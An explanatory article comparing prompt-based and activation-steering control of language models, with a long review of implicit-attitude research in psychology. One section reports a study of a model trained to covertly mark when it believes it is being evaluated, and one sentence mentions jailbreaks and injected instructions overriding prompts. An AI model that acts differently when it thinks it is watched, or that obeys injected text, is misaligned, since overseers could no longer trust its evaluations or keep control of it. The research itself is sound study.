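# When prompt-level and activation-level control of models disagree

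## How do prompts and activation steering each change what a model does?

Prompting and activation steering both control a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, without retraining it. Prompting changes the model's behaviour through the text it receives, such as an instruction, a persona or a few worked examples. Activation steering changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it runs. To make a chatbot more cheerful, someone can write "be cheerful" at the top of the conversation, or find the pattern of activations that goes with cheerful text and add more of it.

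Prompts and activation steering often change a model's behaviour in the same direction, but sometimes only one of them changes it. Such cases raise the question of whether the two methods act on the same dispositions, meaning tendencies to respond in a certain way across a range of situations. Psychologists faced a similar question about people, whose stated attitudes can differ from their quick, automatic reactions. Some concluded that a person can hold two separate attitudes to the same thing.

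A well-known demonstration of an internal edit is *Golden Gate Claude*, which Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024. Its researchers had found a combination of neurons that becomes active when Claude 3 Sonnet encounters a mention or a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and they increased its activation. When a user asked how to spend $10, the altered model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. As Anthropic emphasized, the model had no hidden instruction to play a bridge.

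### Inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can be thousands long, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has 96 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

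Each layer changes the vector by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any point it is the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, so one step looks like this:

new total = old total + attention output + feed-forward output

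Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays unless a later layer subtracts it. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can steer the model by adding another vector, which later layers process along with everything else.

The feed-forward network handles each token separately, while attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. At every token, the model stores a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the content. At a later token, it computes a query and adds in the stored values in proportion to how well their keys match the query. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper about which parts of these systems might count as minds, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays". To predict "basketball" next, the model needs information at "plays" about who is playing. Attention carries "Michael" forward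 to "Jordan", feed-forward networks combine the two names and supply the associated fact, and attention then carries that fact to "plays".

Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens that Llama 3 70B (a mid-sized model from Meta) draws on when it processes its 101st token, with each link carrying 128 numbers.

### What a prompt does

Suppose a conversation opens with "answer politely". Those words get vectors, keys and values like any others. When the model is fifty words into its answer, the instruction can reach the next word only through attention, either directly or by way of the words in between. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, *Sightline* (2026) notes that no other operation moves information between positions. (Some hybrid models have a second route, through what engineers call state-space layers.)

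The person writing the prompt chooses the words, and the model computes their effect. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) describe prompting as activation steering that the model carries out on itself. To measure a prompt's contribution, they took responses that a model had written under the prompt, ran them through the model with and without it, and calculated the difference in activations. In a small Llama model prompted to be sycophantic, that contribution was strong at some tokens and close to zero at others.

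A prompt's effect also depends on the rest of the text. Zhengxuan Wu points out in *On representation steering* (2025) that users can write jailbreaks and injected instructions that override or dilute an earlier prompt.

### What a steering vector does

A steering vector is a direction in activation space that researchers add to the residual stream. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes an early version that Turner and colleagues made from a single pair of texts, by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". Later researchers averaged over many examples. The usual recipe now is difference in means, which Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, set out in symbols. In words:

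v = (average activation on texts with the trait) − (average activation on texts without it)

The edit itself is one line, where h is the activation at some layer and h′ is what replaces it:

h′ = h + (strength) × v

In a model whose vectors have only two entries, two cheerful texts might produce the activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), which average to (4, 5). Two gloomy texts might produce (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average to (1, 1). The steering vector is then (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4). Suppose the model's activation partway through a new answer is (2, 1). Steering with a strength of 0.5 changes it to (2, 1) + 0.5 × (3, 4) = (3.5, 3), which is much nearer the cheerful average. A strength of 2 changes it to (8, 9), far beyond anything the cheerful texts produced.

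Steering too strongly is a practical problem. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. As they increased the strength, most of the behaviours became more visible, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while the text kept getting less coherent.

Researchers also have to decide which texts to average and where in them to read the activations. Bigelow and colleagues read them at the last token of each text. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) averages them over whole responses, using two sets of responses generated from opposite prompts, such as "Respond like a strategic planner." and "Do not plan or outline." Many steering vectors come from prompting in this way, so prompting and steering are less independent than they look. Heyman and Vandeputte stress a remaining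 difference, which is that the usual steering edit makes the same change to the activations at every token it touches, even where a prompt would have had little effect.

### Adding, removing and moving to the middle

Adding a vector is the most common internal edit. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, list two more: removing a direction and moving an activation to a chosen point along a direction.

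Both start from the activation's position along the trait direction, which mathematicians call its projection. First shrink v to length 1. In the example that gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The position of (2, 1) is then 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The gloomy average sits at 1.4 and the cheerful average at 6.4. A single formula covers both edits:

h′ = h − (position of h − target) × u

A target of 0 removes the direction. A target halfway between the two averages, here 3.9, moves the activation to the midpoint. This is what each edit does to the activation (2, 1) and to the cheerful average (4, 5):

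| Edit | Starting from (2, 1), position 2.0 | Starting from (4, 5), position 6.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.5 × v | (3.5, 3), position 4.5 | (5.5, 7), position 8.9 |
| Remove the direction | (0.8, −0.6), position 0 | (0.16, −0.12), position 0 |
| Move to the midpoint | (3.14, 2.52), position 3.9 | (2.5, 3), position 3.9 |

Adding a vector shifts both activations by the same amount, so the gap between them does not change. Removal and the midpoint edit close the gap, so they are the right methods for making a model ignore something, such as a job applicant's race.

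Removal is simpler than the midpoint edit, but it sets the activation's component along the direction to zero, which need not be neutral. In the example, zero lies below even the gloomy average, so removing cheerfulness would leave every activation gloomier than the average gloomy text. Karvonen and Marks ran into a similar problem when removing race and gender directions left some models, notably Google's Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers. They used the midpoint edit instead.

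### What it means for the two to disagree

Here, a method works if it moves the behaviour substantially in the intended direction and leaves the text usable. Prompting and steering agree about a behaviour when both work or both fail, and disagree when only one works. Bas and Novak found agreement on personality traits such as extraversion, but disagreement on impersonating Marie Curie, where prompting worked and steering failed. Karvonen and Marks found the opposite disagreement in hiring decisions, where instructions not to discriminate failed and the midpoint edit worked.

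Those examples come from different models and tasks, but one experiment fills all four cells with a single model. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it takes a prompt to be a test. They then tried to suppress the symbol with system prompts (standing instructions ahead of the conversation) and with a steering vector. One system prompt stated that the exchange was not an evaluation, and another stated that it was deployment, meaning ordinary use. The steering vector pointed from "evaluation" toward "deployment". The percentages below show how often § appeared on two sets of questions. The starting rate was 18.9% on multiple-choice items about safe behaviour and 99.7% on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions.

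| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt works | Agreement. Safety items, "not an evaluation": 0.0% with the prompt, 0.1% with steering | Disagreement. Exam questions, "not an evaluation": 0.1% with the prompt, 90.6% with steering |
| Prompt fails | Disagreement. Safety items, "deployment": 18.5% with the prompt, 0.1% with steering | Agreement. Exam questions, "deployment": 98.3% with the prompt, 90.6% with steering |

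Calling a fall from 99.7% to 90.6% a failure is a judgement, since the prompt did have some effect. The two rows use the same model, questions and vector, and differ only in the wording of the prompt. Anyone who had tried only the "deployment" wording on the safety items would have wrongly reported that steering can change the behaviour and prompting cannot. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that this wording is weaker because telling a model it is in deployment does not rule out that it is also being tested.

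### Badly worded, or beyond the reach of words?

A prompt can fail because it was badly worded or because no wording would have worked. Only the second kind of failure would suggest that steering can do something prompts cannot. That kind is very hard to establish, because however many wordings have failed, an untried one might still work.

Small changes to a prompt can change a model's accuracy substantially. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Sadrieh (2026), reviews earlier work in which formats with the same meaning, differing only in things like spacing and capital letters, produced accuracies up to 76 percentage points apart. In Sadrieh's own tests, a single template was rarely the best or the worst on every example. On average, 54% of the variation within examples came from the pairing of a particular phrasing with a particular example. There may therefore be no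 single best wording, and a prompt that fails on average may still work on some examples.

Those 76 points overstate the problem for a researcher who is careful about phrasing. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and odd spacing lowered even the largest models' accuracy by several points, but that paraphrasing did comparatively little harm. Commercial frontier models were about as susceptible as open ones. If ten sensible paraphrases of an instruction all fail, that is some evidence against the instruction but weaker evidence against prompting in general, because an eleventh prompt might differ in meaning, as "not an evaluation" did.

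The effort put into each method also matters. Bas and Novak searched over a range of steering strengths but used one fixed template for their prompts. Karvonen and Marks tried four anti-bias instructions, which is far from an exhaustive search. Programs can search automatically for effective prompts, and a claim that no wording works would be much stronger if such a search had found none.

Steering failures are just as hard to interpret. The vector may come from poorly chosen texts, or the strength may be wrong, and neither problem is easy to check for. Bas and Novak found that the distance between the two groups of activations did not predict how well a vector would steer. A model can also recover from steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), steered models sometimes broke off an answer and corrected themselves, which never happened in 7,892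 trials without steering. A vector can therefore disturb the model as intended and still have little effect on the finished answer.

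## What are explicit and implicit attitudes, and why were they thought to be separate?

In psychology, an attitude is a tendency to respond favourably or unfavourably to something, such as a person, group or policy. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists measured attitudes by asking people about them. In *Implicit Social Cognition*, Greenwald and Banaji (1995) counted 47 studies that measured attitudes in the 1989 issues of four journals. All 47 used a direct measure, such as a rating scale. Only six also used an indirect measure, which does not alert people to the attitude under study.

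Greenwald and Banaji thought that psychologists were missing implicit attitudes by relying on self-report. They defined these as traces of past experience that affect how favourably a person feels, thinks or acts toward something, and that the person does not correctly identify. An explicit attitude is one that the person can report. An implicit attitude can come even from an experience the person remembers. For example, a student may remember getting a high grade in a course and still not suspect that the grade is affecting her answers on the course evaluation form.

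Much of the evidence in 1995 came from studies of influences that people didn't notice. In a telephone survey by Schwarz and Clore, people reported a better quality of life on sunny days than on rainy ones, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer asked about the weather early in the call. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a teacher who acted either warmly or coldly. Students who saw the cold version disliked his accent and mannerisms, which were the same in both versions, and wrongly believed that these traits had made them like him less.

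Neither result requires two attitudes to the same thing. The people in the survey could have had a single opinion of their lives. Greenwald and Banaji used "dissociation" for cases in which an indirect measure of an attitude disagrees with a direct one. They found these cases especially interesting, but an attitude could count as implicit without a dissociation. The stronger idea, that people hold two separate attitudes, gained support once psychologists had a quick way to look for disagreements.

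### The Implicit Association Test

*Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the Implicit Association Test, or IAT. A person sorts words or pictures as fast as possible using two keys, and the researcher compares their speed under two ways of assigning categories to the keys. The assumption is that people respond faster when two categories they associate with each other share a key.

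One of the first versions compared flowers with insects. Words such as "tulip", "wasp", "happy" and "rotten" appear one at a time, and the person presses the left or right key for each. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, set out what has become the standard sequence of seven blocks. Applied to flowers and insects, it looks like this:

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
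|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Flower | Insect |
| 2 | 20 | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
| 3 | 20 | Flower or pleasant | Insect or unpleasant |
| 4 | 40 | Flower or pleasant | Insect or unpleasant |
| 5 | 20 | Insect | Flower |
| 6 | 20 | Insect or pleasant | Flower or unpleasant |
| 7 | 40 | Insect or pleasant | Flower or unpleasant |

In blocks 3 and 4, "tulip" and "happy" both go to the left. In blocks 6 and 7, "wasp" and "happy" go to the left, and "tulip" and "rotten" go to the right. Most people find this second arrangement harder. In 1998, 32 students took this test and a similar one that compared musical instruments with weapons. They were slower under the harder arrangement by an average of 223 milliseconds when it came second and 129 milliseconds when it came first. Because the order affects the results this much, researchers usually have half of the participants do the insect-and-pleasant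 blocks first.

The scoring method that most researchers now use also dates from 2003. Lane, Banaji and colleagues (2007) list its steps in a later part of the same series of papers. Researchers first discard any response that took longer than 10 seconds. They also discard everything from a participant who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 0.3 seconds, since that person was probably pressing keys without reading. Suppose that a remaining participant has these (invented) average times, in milliseconds:

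| | Flower + pleasant | Insect + pleasant | Difference | Standard deviation | Difference ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks 3 and 6 | 800 | 1,000 | 200 | 400 | 0.50 |
| Blocks 4 and 7 | 700 | 820 | 120 | 300 | 0.40 |

The standard deviation measures how much this person's times vary from trial to trial, taking both blocks in the row together. The final score, called D, is 0.45, the average of the two numbers in the last column.

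Without dividing by the standard deviations, slow responders would tend to get more extreme scores whatever their attitudes. Someone who took exactly twice as long over every word would have differences of 400 and 240 milliseconds, but the standard deviations would double too, so D would still be 0.45.

A positive D in this example indicates a preference for flowers over insects, but not whether the person likes insects, because the test always compares the two. A score of zero means the person responded equally fast under both arrangements, which the test's inventors interpret as no preference.

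### Disagreements with self-report

The IAT became famous for a result from 26 white American students, who sorted pleasant and unpleasant words along with names more common among Black or white Americans. They were on average 179 milliseconds slower when Black names shared a key with pleasant words than when white names did. On a questionnaire with scales such as "beautiful–ugly", 19 of the 26 rated the two groups equally or rated Black people more favourably, but 18 of those 19 had IAT scores that favoured white people.

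The test and the questionnaires also ranked the students differently. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation between two measures, and 0 means no linear relation. The questionnaires correlated with one another at about 0.50, but with the IAT at only 0.14. Greenwald and colleagues noted that the IAT result might reflect white students' unfamiliarity with the Black names rather than bias. Lane and colleagues report that several later studies ruled this out.

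Banaji did not think that people were lying when they reported neutral attitudes on questionnaires. "They truly believe that their attitude is neutral," she said in Harvard Magazine's *Stealthy Attitudes* (2002), and she described the split between such reports and IAT results as a dissociation.

The gap between explicit and implicit attitudes depends heavily on the topic. Lane and colleagues summarized more than 2.5 million tests completed by visitors to two public websites. The IAT's correlation with self-report was 0.13 for attitudes to young and old people and 0.31 for attitudes to race, but above 0.7 for two contests between American presidential candidates. Anyone who thinks people hold two attitudes has to explain why the two agree so closely about presidential candidates.

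A weak correlation cannot establish that there are two attitudes, because two noisy measures of a single attitude would also correlate weakly. This has been easy to overlook because psychologists have used "implicit" both for a kind of measure and for a kind of mental process. In *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) recommend using it to mean "indirectly measured". They warn against treating it as a synonym for "unconscious", since an indirect measure can pick up conscious processes too. On their usage, a gap between the IAT and a questionnaire is a gap between two measurements, and inferring two attitudes from it requires a theory.

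### Two attitudes, one attitude or two processes

In *A Model of Dual Attitudes* (2000), Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler argued that a new attitude can override an old one without replacing it. Suppose someone grew up hearing that people from the next town were dishonest, then learned as an adult that the stories were false. In their model, this person would hold both a friendly explicit attitude and a hostile implicit one in memory. The implicit attitude comes to mind automatically, while retrieving the explicit one takes mental capacity, so the old hostility can come out when the person is hurried or distracted.

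If Wilson and colleagues are right, the correction should improve the person's ratings of the townspeople but may leave the IAT score unchanged. They concluded that earlier researchers, by measuring only explicit attitudes, may have exaggerated how easily attitudes change.

Russell Fazio had proposed a simpler theory in 1990. In his MODE model, short for "motivation and opportunity as determinants", a person needs only one stored evaluation, which comes to mind automatically when they encounter the object. *The MODE model* (Fazio and Olson, 2013) describes the basic distinction as one between spontaneous and deliberative routes from attitude to behaviour. People act on the stored evaluation unless they have both the motivation and the time to deliberate. Deliberation lets them respond differently, for instance by giving the answer they consider fair on a questionnaire, but the IAT leaves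 little time for it.

The MODE model is mainly a theory of how attitudes affect behaviour, so it has less direct implications for how new information affects attitudes. If learning the truth about the next town changes the stored evaluation, both ratings and IAT scores should improve. If it only convinces the person that voicing the old suspicion would be unfair, the ratings should improve but the IAT score should not change. A gap between the two measures is therefore not evidence of a second attitude.

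Some of the 1998 results fit this theory well. People have little reason to hide a dislike of wasps, and in the tests about flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, self-reported preferences were slightly stronger than those on the IAT (average effect sizes of 1.68 and 1.50). On race, where people have more reason to watch what they say, the effect size was 0.30 for self-reports and 1.13 for the IAT. The high correlations for presidential candidates also fit the theory. But the students answered anonymously and in private, so Greenwald and colleagues suggested that they may have been protecting their view of themselves more than their reputation with others.

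Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen published a third theory, the associative-propositional evaluation model, in 2006. It distinguishes two processes, whereas Wilson and colleagues distinguished two stored attitudes. In the associative process, thinking of the next town activates whatever the person has learned to connect with it, which produces a quick good or bad feeling. In the propositional process, the person turns that feeling into a proposition, such as "those people are bad", and checks it against their other beliefs. Their questionnaire answer normally follows the feeling, unless the proposition conflicts with one of those beliefs. IAT scores mainly reflect the associations.

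In *A Patchier Picture Still*, a philosophical paper on the structure of these attitudes, Stammers (2017) explains how associations change on this theory. A link forms when someone repeatedly encounters two things together. It weakens only after they have encountered one many times without the other, or with something else in the other's place. So if the person learned that the stories about the town were false, they would reject the proposition and give kinder ratings, but they would still associate the town with dishonesty.

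The two processes also influence each other. Repeated pleasant encounters with the townspeople would change the person's associations, which would change the feeling and then the ratings. Reasoning can also bring new associations to mind, as when the person stops repeating "they are not dishonest" and thinks instead of a particular neighbour who returned a lost wallet. That could improve the IAT score as well. The theory can accommodate many patterns of results, which also makes it hard to refute.

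### Two kinds of information, two directions

In *Of Two Minds*, Rydell, McConnell and colleagues (2006) tried to change the two kinds of attitude separately. Participants formed an impression of a stranger from two sources. They read descriptions of his behaviour, which they could think about and remember. They were also shown positive or negative words, repeatedly paired with him and flashed too briefly to notice consciously. Participants who read about kind acts were shown negative words, and those who read about unkind acts were shown positive words.

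Participants then rated the stranger and took an IAT about him. Their ratings matched the behaviour they had read about, while their IAT scores matched the flashed words, so someone who had read about kind acts reported liking him but had an IAT score in the opposite direction. In a second phase, the researchers reversed both kinds of information, and the ratings and IAT scores both reversed accordingly.

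This was a double dissociation: the two measures moved in opposite directions. That is much harder to explain away than a weak correlation. If the IAT were only a less sensitive measure of the same attitude, it should have shown a small change or none. Participants also had no obvious reason to disguise their opinion of a man they had just encountered in a laboratory. Heycke, Haaf and Stahl, who later retested the result, note that psychologists considered it among the strongest evidence for two-process theories.

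A defender of the MODE model could reply that the flashed words may have shaped the one stored evaluation, while participants filled in the rating scales by thinking back over the behaviour they had read about. But then the remembered behaviour would serve most of the functions of a second attitude, and the remaining disagreement with Wilson and colleagues would be partly about what to call it.

In related work from the same year, Rydell and others gave people who had formed one impression varying amounts of information that contradicted it. The participants' explicit attitudes changed quickly after a small amount, while their implicit attitudes changed slowly and steadily as more accumulated. On its own, this result is weaker evidence for two separate attitudes, since a single attitude could produce something similar if one test responded to change faster than the other.

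*Of Two Minds* combined two ways of changing an attitude with two ways of measuring it. Researchers often compare the effects of prompting and activation steering on a single measure of a model, as Donnelly and colleagues did with the § symbol. To see a pattern like the one in *Of Two Minds*, they would also need a second measure, such as what the model reports about itself.

### The case for beliefs

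The psychologist Jan De Houwer and the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argue that indirect measures reflect not only associations but also propositions, which have the same structure as ordinary beliefs. Unlike an association, a proposition specifies how two things are related. A person who knows only that aspirin and headaches go together cannot tell whether aspirin causes headaches or cures them.

Mandelbaum agrees with the dual theories that implicit attitudes are typically unconscious, but disagrees about their structure. This disagreement can be tested. As Stammers explains, if associations change only through repeated experience, then an attitude that changes after a single statement is not an association.

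An experiment by Gregg, Seibt and Banaji (2006) comes close to that test. Half of the participants read one sentence stating which of two invented tribes was peaceful and civilized and which was savage. The other half went through 240 trials that paired each tribe with the same traits. The two groups then showed equally strong preferences on the IAT. If the IAT detects links that build up through repetition, the group that went through 240 trials should have shown a stronger preference.

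The researchers next tried to reverse the preferences. The first group read that the descriptions now applied the other way round, and their IAT preferences weakened. The second group went through a long series of reversed pairings, which had no effect. A simple associative theory would predict the opposite, that repeated pairings would change preferences more than a statement would.

The reversal was only partial, which still gives Wilson and colleagues' account some support. Participants had been told plainly that the facts were the other way round, but part of their original preference survived, as it would if a new attitude had overridden the old one without erasing it. The tribes were also fictional and the attitudes minutes old, so the experiment may reveal little about attitudes absorbed over decades. A sentence that calls a tribe savage also places "tribe" next to "savage", which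 might be enough to create an association in an attentive reader.

An experiment by Peters and Gawronski, which Stammers also describes, helps with this last objection. Participants saw pictures of four unknown people alongside words for good or bad traits, and learned that some of the words were true of the person and others were the opposite of the truth. An indirect measure showed unfavourable attitudes towards the people whom positive words had falsely described, even though their pictures had appeared with those positive words. Participants had evidently taken account of whether the words were true, which they could not have done by registering only which words appeared with which person.

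Some philosophers accept this evidence but still regard implicit attitudes as a separate kind. Neil Levy grants that implicit attitudes may be propositional but argues that they respond to evidence much less consistently than beliefs do. A person might drop a prejudice after hearing one good argument but keep it after hearing another. Stammers replies that some conscious, openly held beliefs are at least as unresponsive to evidence as some implicit attitudes. She places both on one continuum, with typical implicit attitudes at one end, typical beliefs at the other and an overlap in the middle.

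## Which findings about implicit attitudes held up when they were retested?

Psychologists have since retested the findings in *Of Two Minds* and several other well-known claims about implicit attitudes. In some of these studies, the researchers registered their plans before collecting data, which stops them from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked. The results count against the idea that people hold two separate attitudes to the same thing, but give more support to the more modest idea that people have quick, automatic reactions they may not endorse.

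### Words flashed too briefly to notice

In the original experiment, people's ratings of a stranger followed the behaviour they had read about, while their IAT scores followed words flashed on a screen. Heycke and colleagues published two registered replications in 2018, and the indirect measures did not follow the flashed words in either. After collecting the data for the first, they learned that the original team had used different target words, so a defender could have attributed that failure to the materials, but the second replication failed too. They also reworded some descriptions of the stranger's behaviour because the originals contained some of the flashed words.

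A later paper, *Of Two Minds: A registered replication*, reports two more attempts, with 593 people in four countries and three languages. The researchers flashed the words for between 13 and 27 milliseconds. The range was sensible because a failure at one duration might only mean that the words went by too fast to have any effect. They found overwhelming evidence against the dissociation and called the original result "replicably non-replicable".

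After four failed retests, this experiment isn't reliable evidence that people can hold two attitudes. The failures don't rule that out, and they don't affect the related finding that explicit attitudes change faster than implicit ones, but that finding was always weaker evidence.

### Learning without noticing

People tend to like something more after repeatedly seeing it with pleasant things, and less after seeing it with unpleasant ones. Psychologists call this evaluative conditioning, and Gawronski and Bodenhausen's two-process theory treats it as a main way of changing implicit attitudes. If it also works on people who never notice the pairings, that is a problem for De Houwer's view that attitudes consist of propositions, because it is hard to see how someone could form a proposition about a pairing they didn't notice.

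The best-known evidence that people can form an attitude without noticing its source came from an experiment by Michael Olson and Russell Fazio in 2001. Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, repeated it with 1,478 people in 12 laboratories, using a procedure that Olson and Fazio had approved. Participants watched a stream of pictures and words and pressed the space bar whenever a particular Pokémon appeared. Each of the five rounds had 86 trials of 1.5 seconds. In eight of these trials, one of two other Pokémon appeared beside a word or picture, which was always pleasant for one Pokémon and always unpleasant for the other. By the end, participants had seen each of these two paired 20 times.

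Participants then chose quickly between pairs of images, and the researchers calculated how strongly they preferred the Pokémon from the pleasant pairings. Last came questions about what they had noticed. The researchers wanted to know whether people who had noticed nothing still had a preference, so they had to decide who counted as having noticed. They registered four rules in advance:

| Whom the rule excludes as aware | Share excluded | Preference among the rest (g) | 95% confidence interval |
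|---|---|---|---|
| People who described both pairings correctly in their own words (the original rule) | 9.2% | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| People who mentioned any systematic pairing | 31.9% | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.13 |
| People who agreed, once told about such pairings, that they had seen them | 48.9% | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| People who agreed and also picked out the right characters | 28.3% | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |

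The g column gives the size of the preference in standard deviations. Under the original rule the effect is small but statistically significant, so in that sense the experiment replicated. Under the other three rules it is not significant. However, the four estimates do not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.43), so they don't show that the effect depends on the rule. An estimate of 0.12 that is just distinguishable from zero and an estimate of 0.05 that isn't could easily reflect the same effect, measured with some noise.

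The researchers who ran the study disagreed about what it showed. According to Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022), in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?*, Olson and Fazio considered it an "unqualified" success, while some of their co-authors took the same results as evidence against unaware learning. Kurdi and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found a problem with the original rule, which counted people as unaware if they correctly described only one of the two pairings, or if they noticed the pairings but mixed up the two characters. When they separated fully unaware people from partly aware ones, they found that the partly aware group was responsible for the effect. The four rules, taken together, were also quite unreliable as measures of awareness.

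Questions asked at the end also depend on memory. A person might notice a pairing, form a preference because of it, and then forget the pairing before the questionnaire. So even a solid effect among people who reported no pairing would not prove that they had learned without noticing.

The earlier literature adds little evidence for the effect. Moran and colleagues collected 23 previous studies that used this task and found an average effect of 0.20, which fell to a non-significant 0.07 when they corrected for selective publication. If the true effect is 0.12, a typical earlier study had about a 14% chance of detecting it, yet 48% of the published studies reported a significant result.

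The experiment also used a direct measure, since participants chose the image they preferred. Even an undisputed effect would have been evidence that people can learn without noticing, but not that they have a second attitude.

### Changing the score and changing the behaviour

Theories that separate automatic from deliberate processes also implied that changing people's automatic associations could reduce discrimination, addiction and other unwanted behaviour. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants to test this. They sorted the procedures into 12 categories and used network meta-analysis, which can compare two procedures that no single study has compared. If one study tests A against B and another tests A against C, together they give an estimate of B against C.

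Some procedures changed scores on indirect measures slightly. The successful categories of procedure had average effects of 0.14 to 0.29 standard deviations, and signs of publication bias suggest that the true effects are smaller. The largest average came from giving people a goal that worked against the bias. In one study of such goals, Germans were instructed to fake a pro-Turkish IAT score, so scores can change without a change in attitude.

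Behaviour changed even less. Procedures that directly weakened an association changed behaviour by 0.10 standard deviations, which Forscher and colleagues call trivial. The one exception was six procedures that made people feel threatened, which changed behaviour by 0.39. But those six had almost no effect on indirect measures (0.05), so their effect on behaviour is very unlikely to have come from a change in implicit attitudes.

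The researchers also looked for mediation, meaning that a procedure changes behaviour through its effect on the indirect measure. They estimated this by multiplying the procedure's effect on the indirect measure by that measure's own link with behaviour. They found no mediation of behaviour in the 63 samples with usable data, and none of self-reports in a larger set of 187.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A typical effect of 0.23 standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.12 between the procedure and the score, and the average correlation between scores and behaviour was 0.09. Multiplying the two correlations gives about 0.01, which would be hard to distinguish from zero with 63 samples even if the procedures did change behaviour by changing scores. Still, if these averages are about right, changing people's scores with the usual procedures is a very inefficient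 way to change what they do.

The studies were also limited because 82% of the samples consisted entirely of university students and fewer than 7% included a measurement after the first session. Results from later measurements are discouraging. Forscher and colleagues cite a series of experiments in which nine procedures immediately reduced bias on indirect measures but had little or no effect days later.

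Forscher and colleagues also left out studies in which people formed new attitudes, which have produced different results. In one experiment they describe, Smith, Ratliff and Nosek told two samples of more than 600 people about new policy proposals and randomly attributed each one to Democrats or Republicans. Implicit attitudes to the proposals fully accounted for the party label's effect on explicit attitudes, both immediately and five days later. The two kinds of attitude may therefore be closely connected when they first form and less so after years of experience. Forscher and colleagues regard the discrepancy as unexplained.

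### Predicting behaviour

A test can help predict behaviour even if nobody knows how to change what it measures. Three meta-analyses differ considerably on how well indirect measures do this. Greenwald and others (2009) estimated an average correlation with behaviour of 0.27. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) estimated 0.14, and a team led by Benedek Kurdi (2019) estimated 0.10. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in people's behaviour that is associated with the measures, which is about 7%, 2% and 1%.

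The figure fell partly because Oswald and colleagues looked only at bias between racial and ethnic groups. Indirect measures predict behaviour worst on topics such as race, where people's automatic reactions and deliberate judgements often conflict. Oswald and colleagues also counted a wide range of outcomes, from policy preferences to brain activity. The higher figure from 2009 therefore isn't simply a mistake, but it's the wrong one to quote about racial discrimination, the topic people quote it on most.

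Defenders of the IAT reply that small biases could add up over thousands of decisions. This is possible, but even some defenders accept that it still needs evidence.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, a persistent critic of the IAT, found no support for the claim that it adds a practically significant amount to what a questionnaire predicts. Researchers on opposing sides of such disputes designed a study together to try to settle them. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026) examined how well indirect measures predict discrimination in a sample of white Americans.

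The work has not ended the argument. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how attitudes and behaviour would be related if they were measured without error. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), which criticizes the work, reports that the implicit attitude predicted behaviour with an effect of about 0.16 and that raw IAT scores would predict it less well.

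The criticism is that the study's statistical model treated everything its two very similar IATs had in common as implicit attitude. But two tests in the same format will agree partly because of the format, for instance because some people are better than others at switching between sorting rules. Counting that overlap as attitude would make implicit attitudes look more separate from explicit ones than they are. Replication Index reports that models without this assumption also fit the data and show a much stronger correlation between the two kinds of attitude. If this is right, the number of attitudes researchers find in a dataset can depend on a single assumption in their model.

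### Stability over time

Suppose three people take an IAT twice, a month apart. In the first session, they respond more slowly under the harder arrangement by 100, 150 and 200 milliseconds. In the second, the same people, in the same order, are slower by 200, 100 and 150. The average is 150 both times, but the person with the weakest preference in the first session has the strongest in the second.

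Sripada (2022), in *Whether implicit attitudes exist is one question*, notes that the average effect on the race IAT is very stable over time, but individual scores are not. Forscher and colleagues report that in experiments that measured people before and after a procedure, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.35 for indirect measures and 0.74 for direct ones such as questionnaires. The gap is large, but these aren't clean estimates of stability, since many of the participants had just gone through something designed to change their scores, and the two figures come from different numbers of samples (57 and 24).

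This gap in stability is also awkward for Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler's account. If an implicit attitude is an old one that remains in memory, we would expect a measure of it to be at least as stable as a questionnaire.

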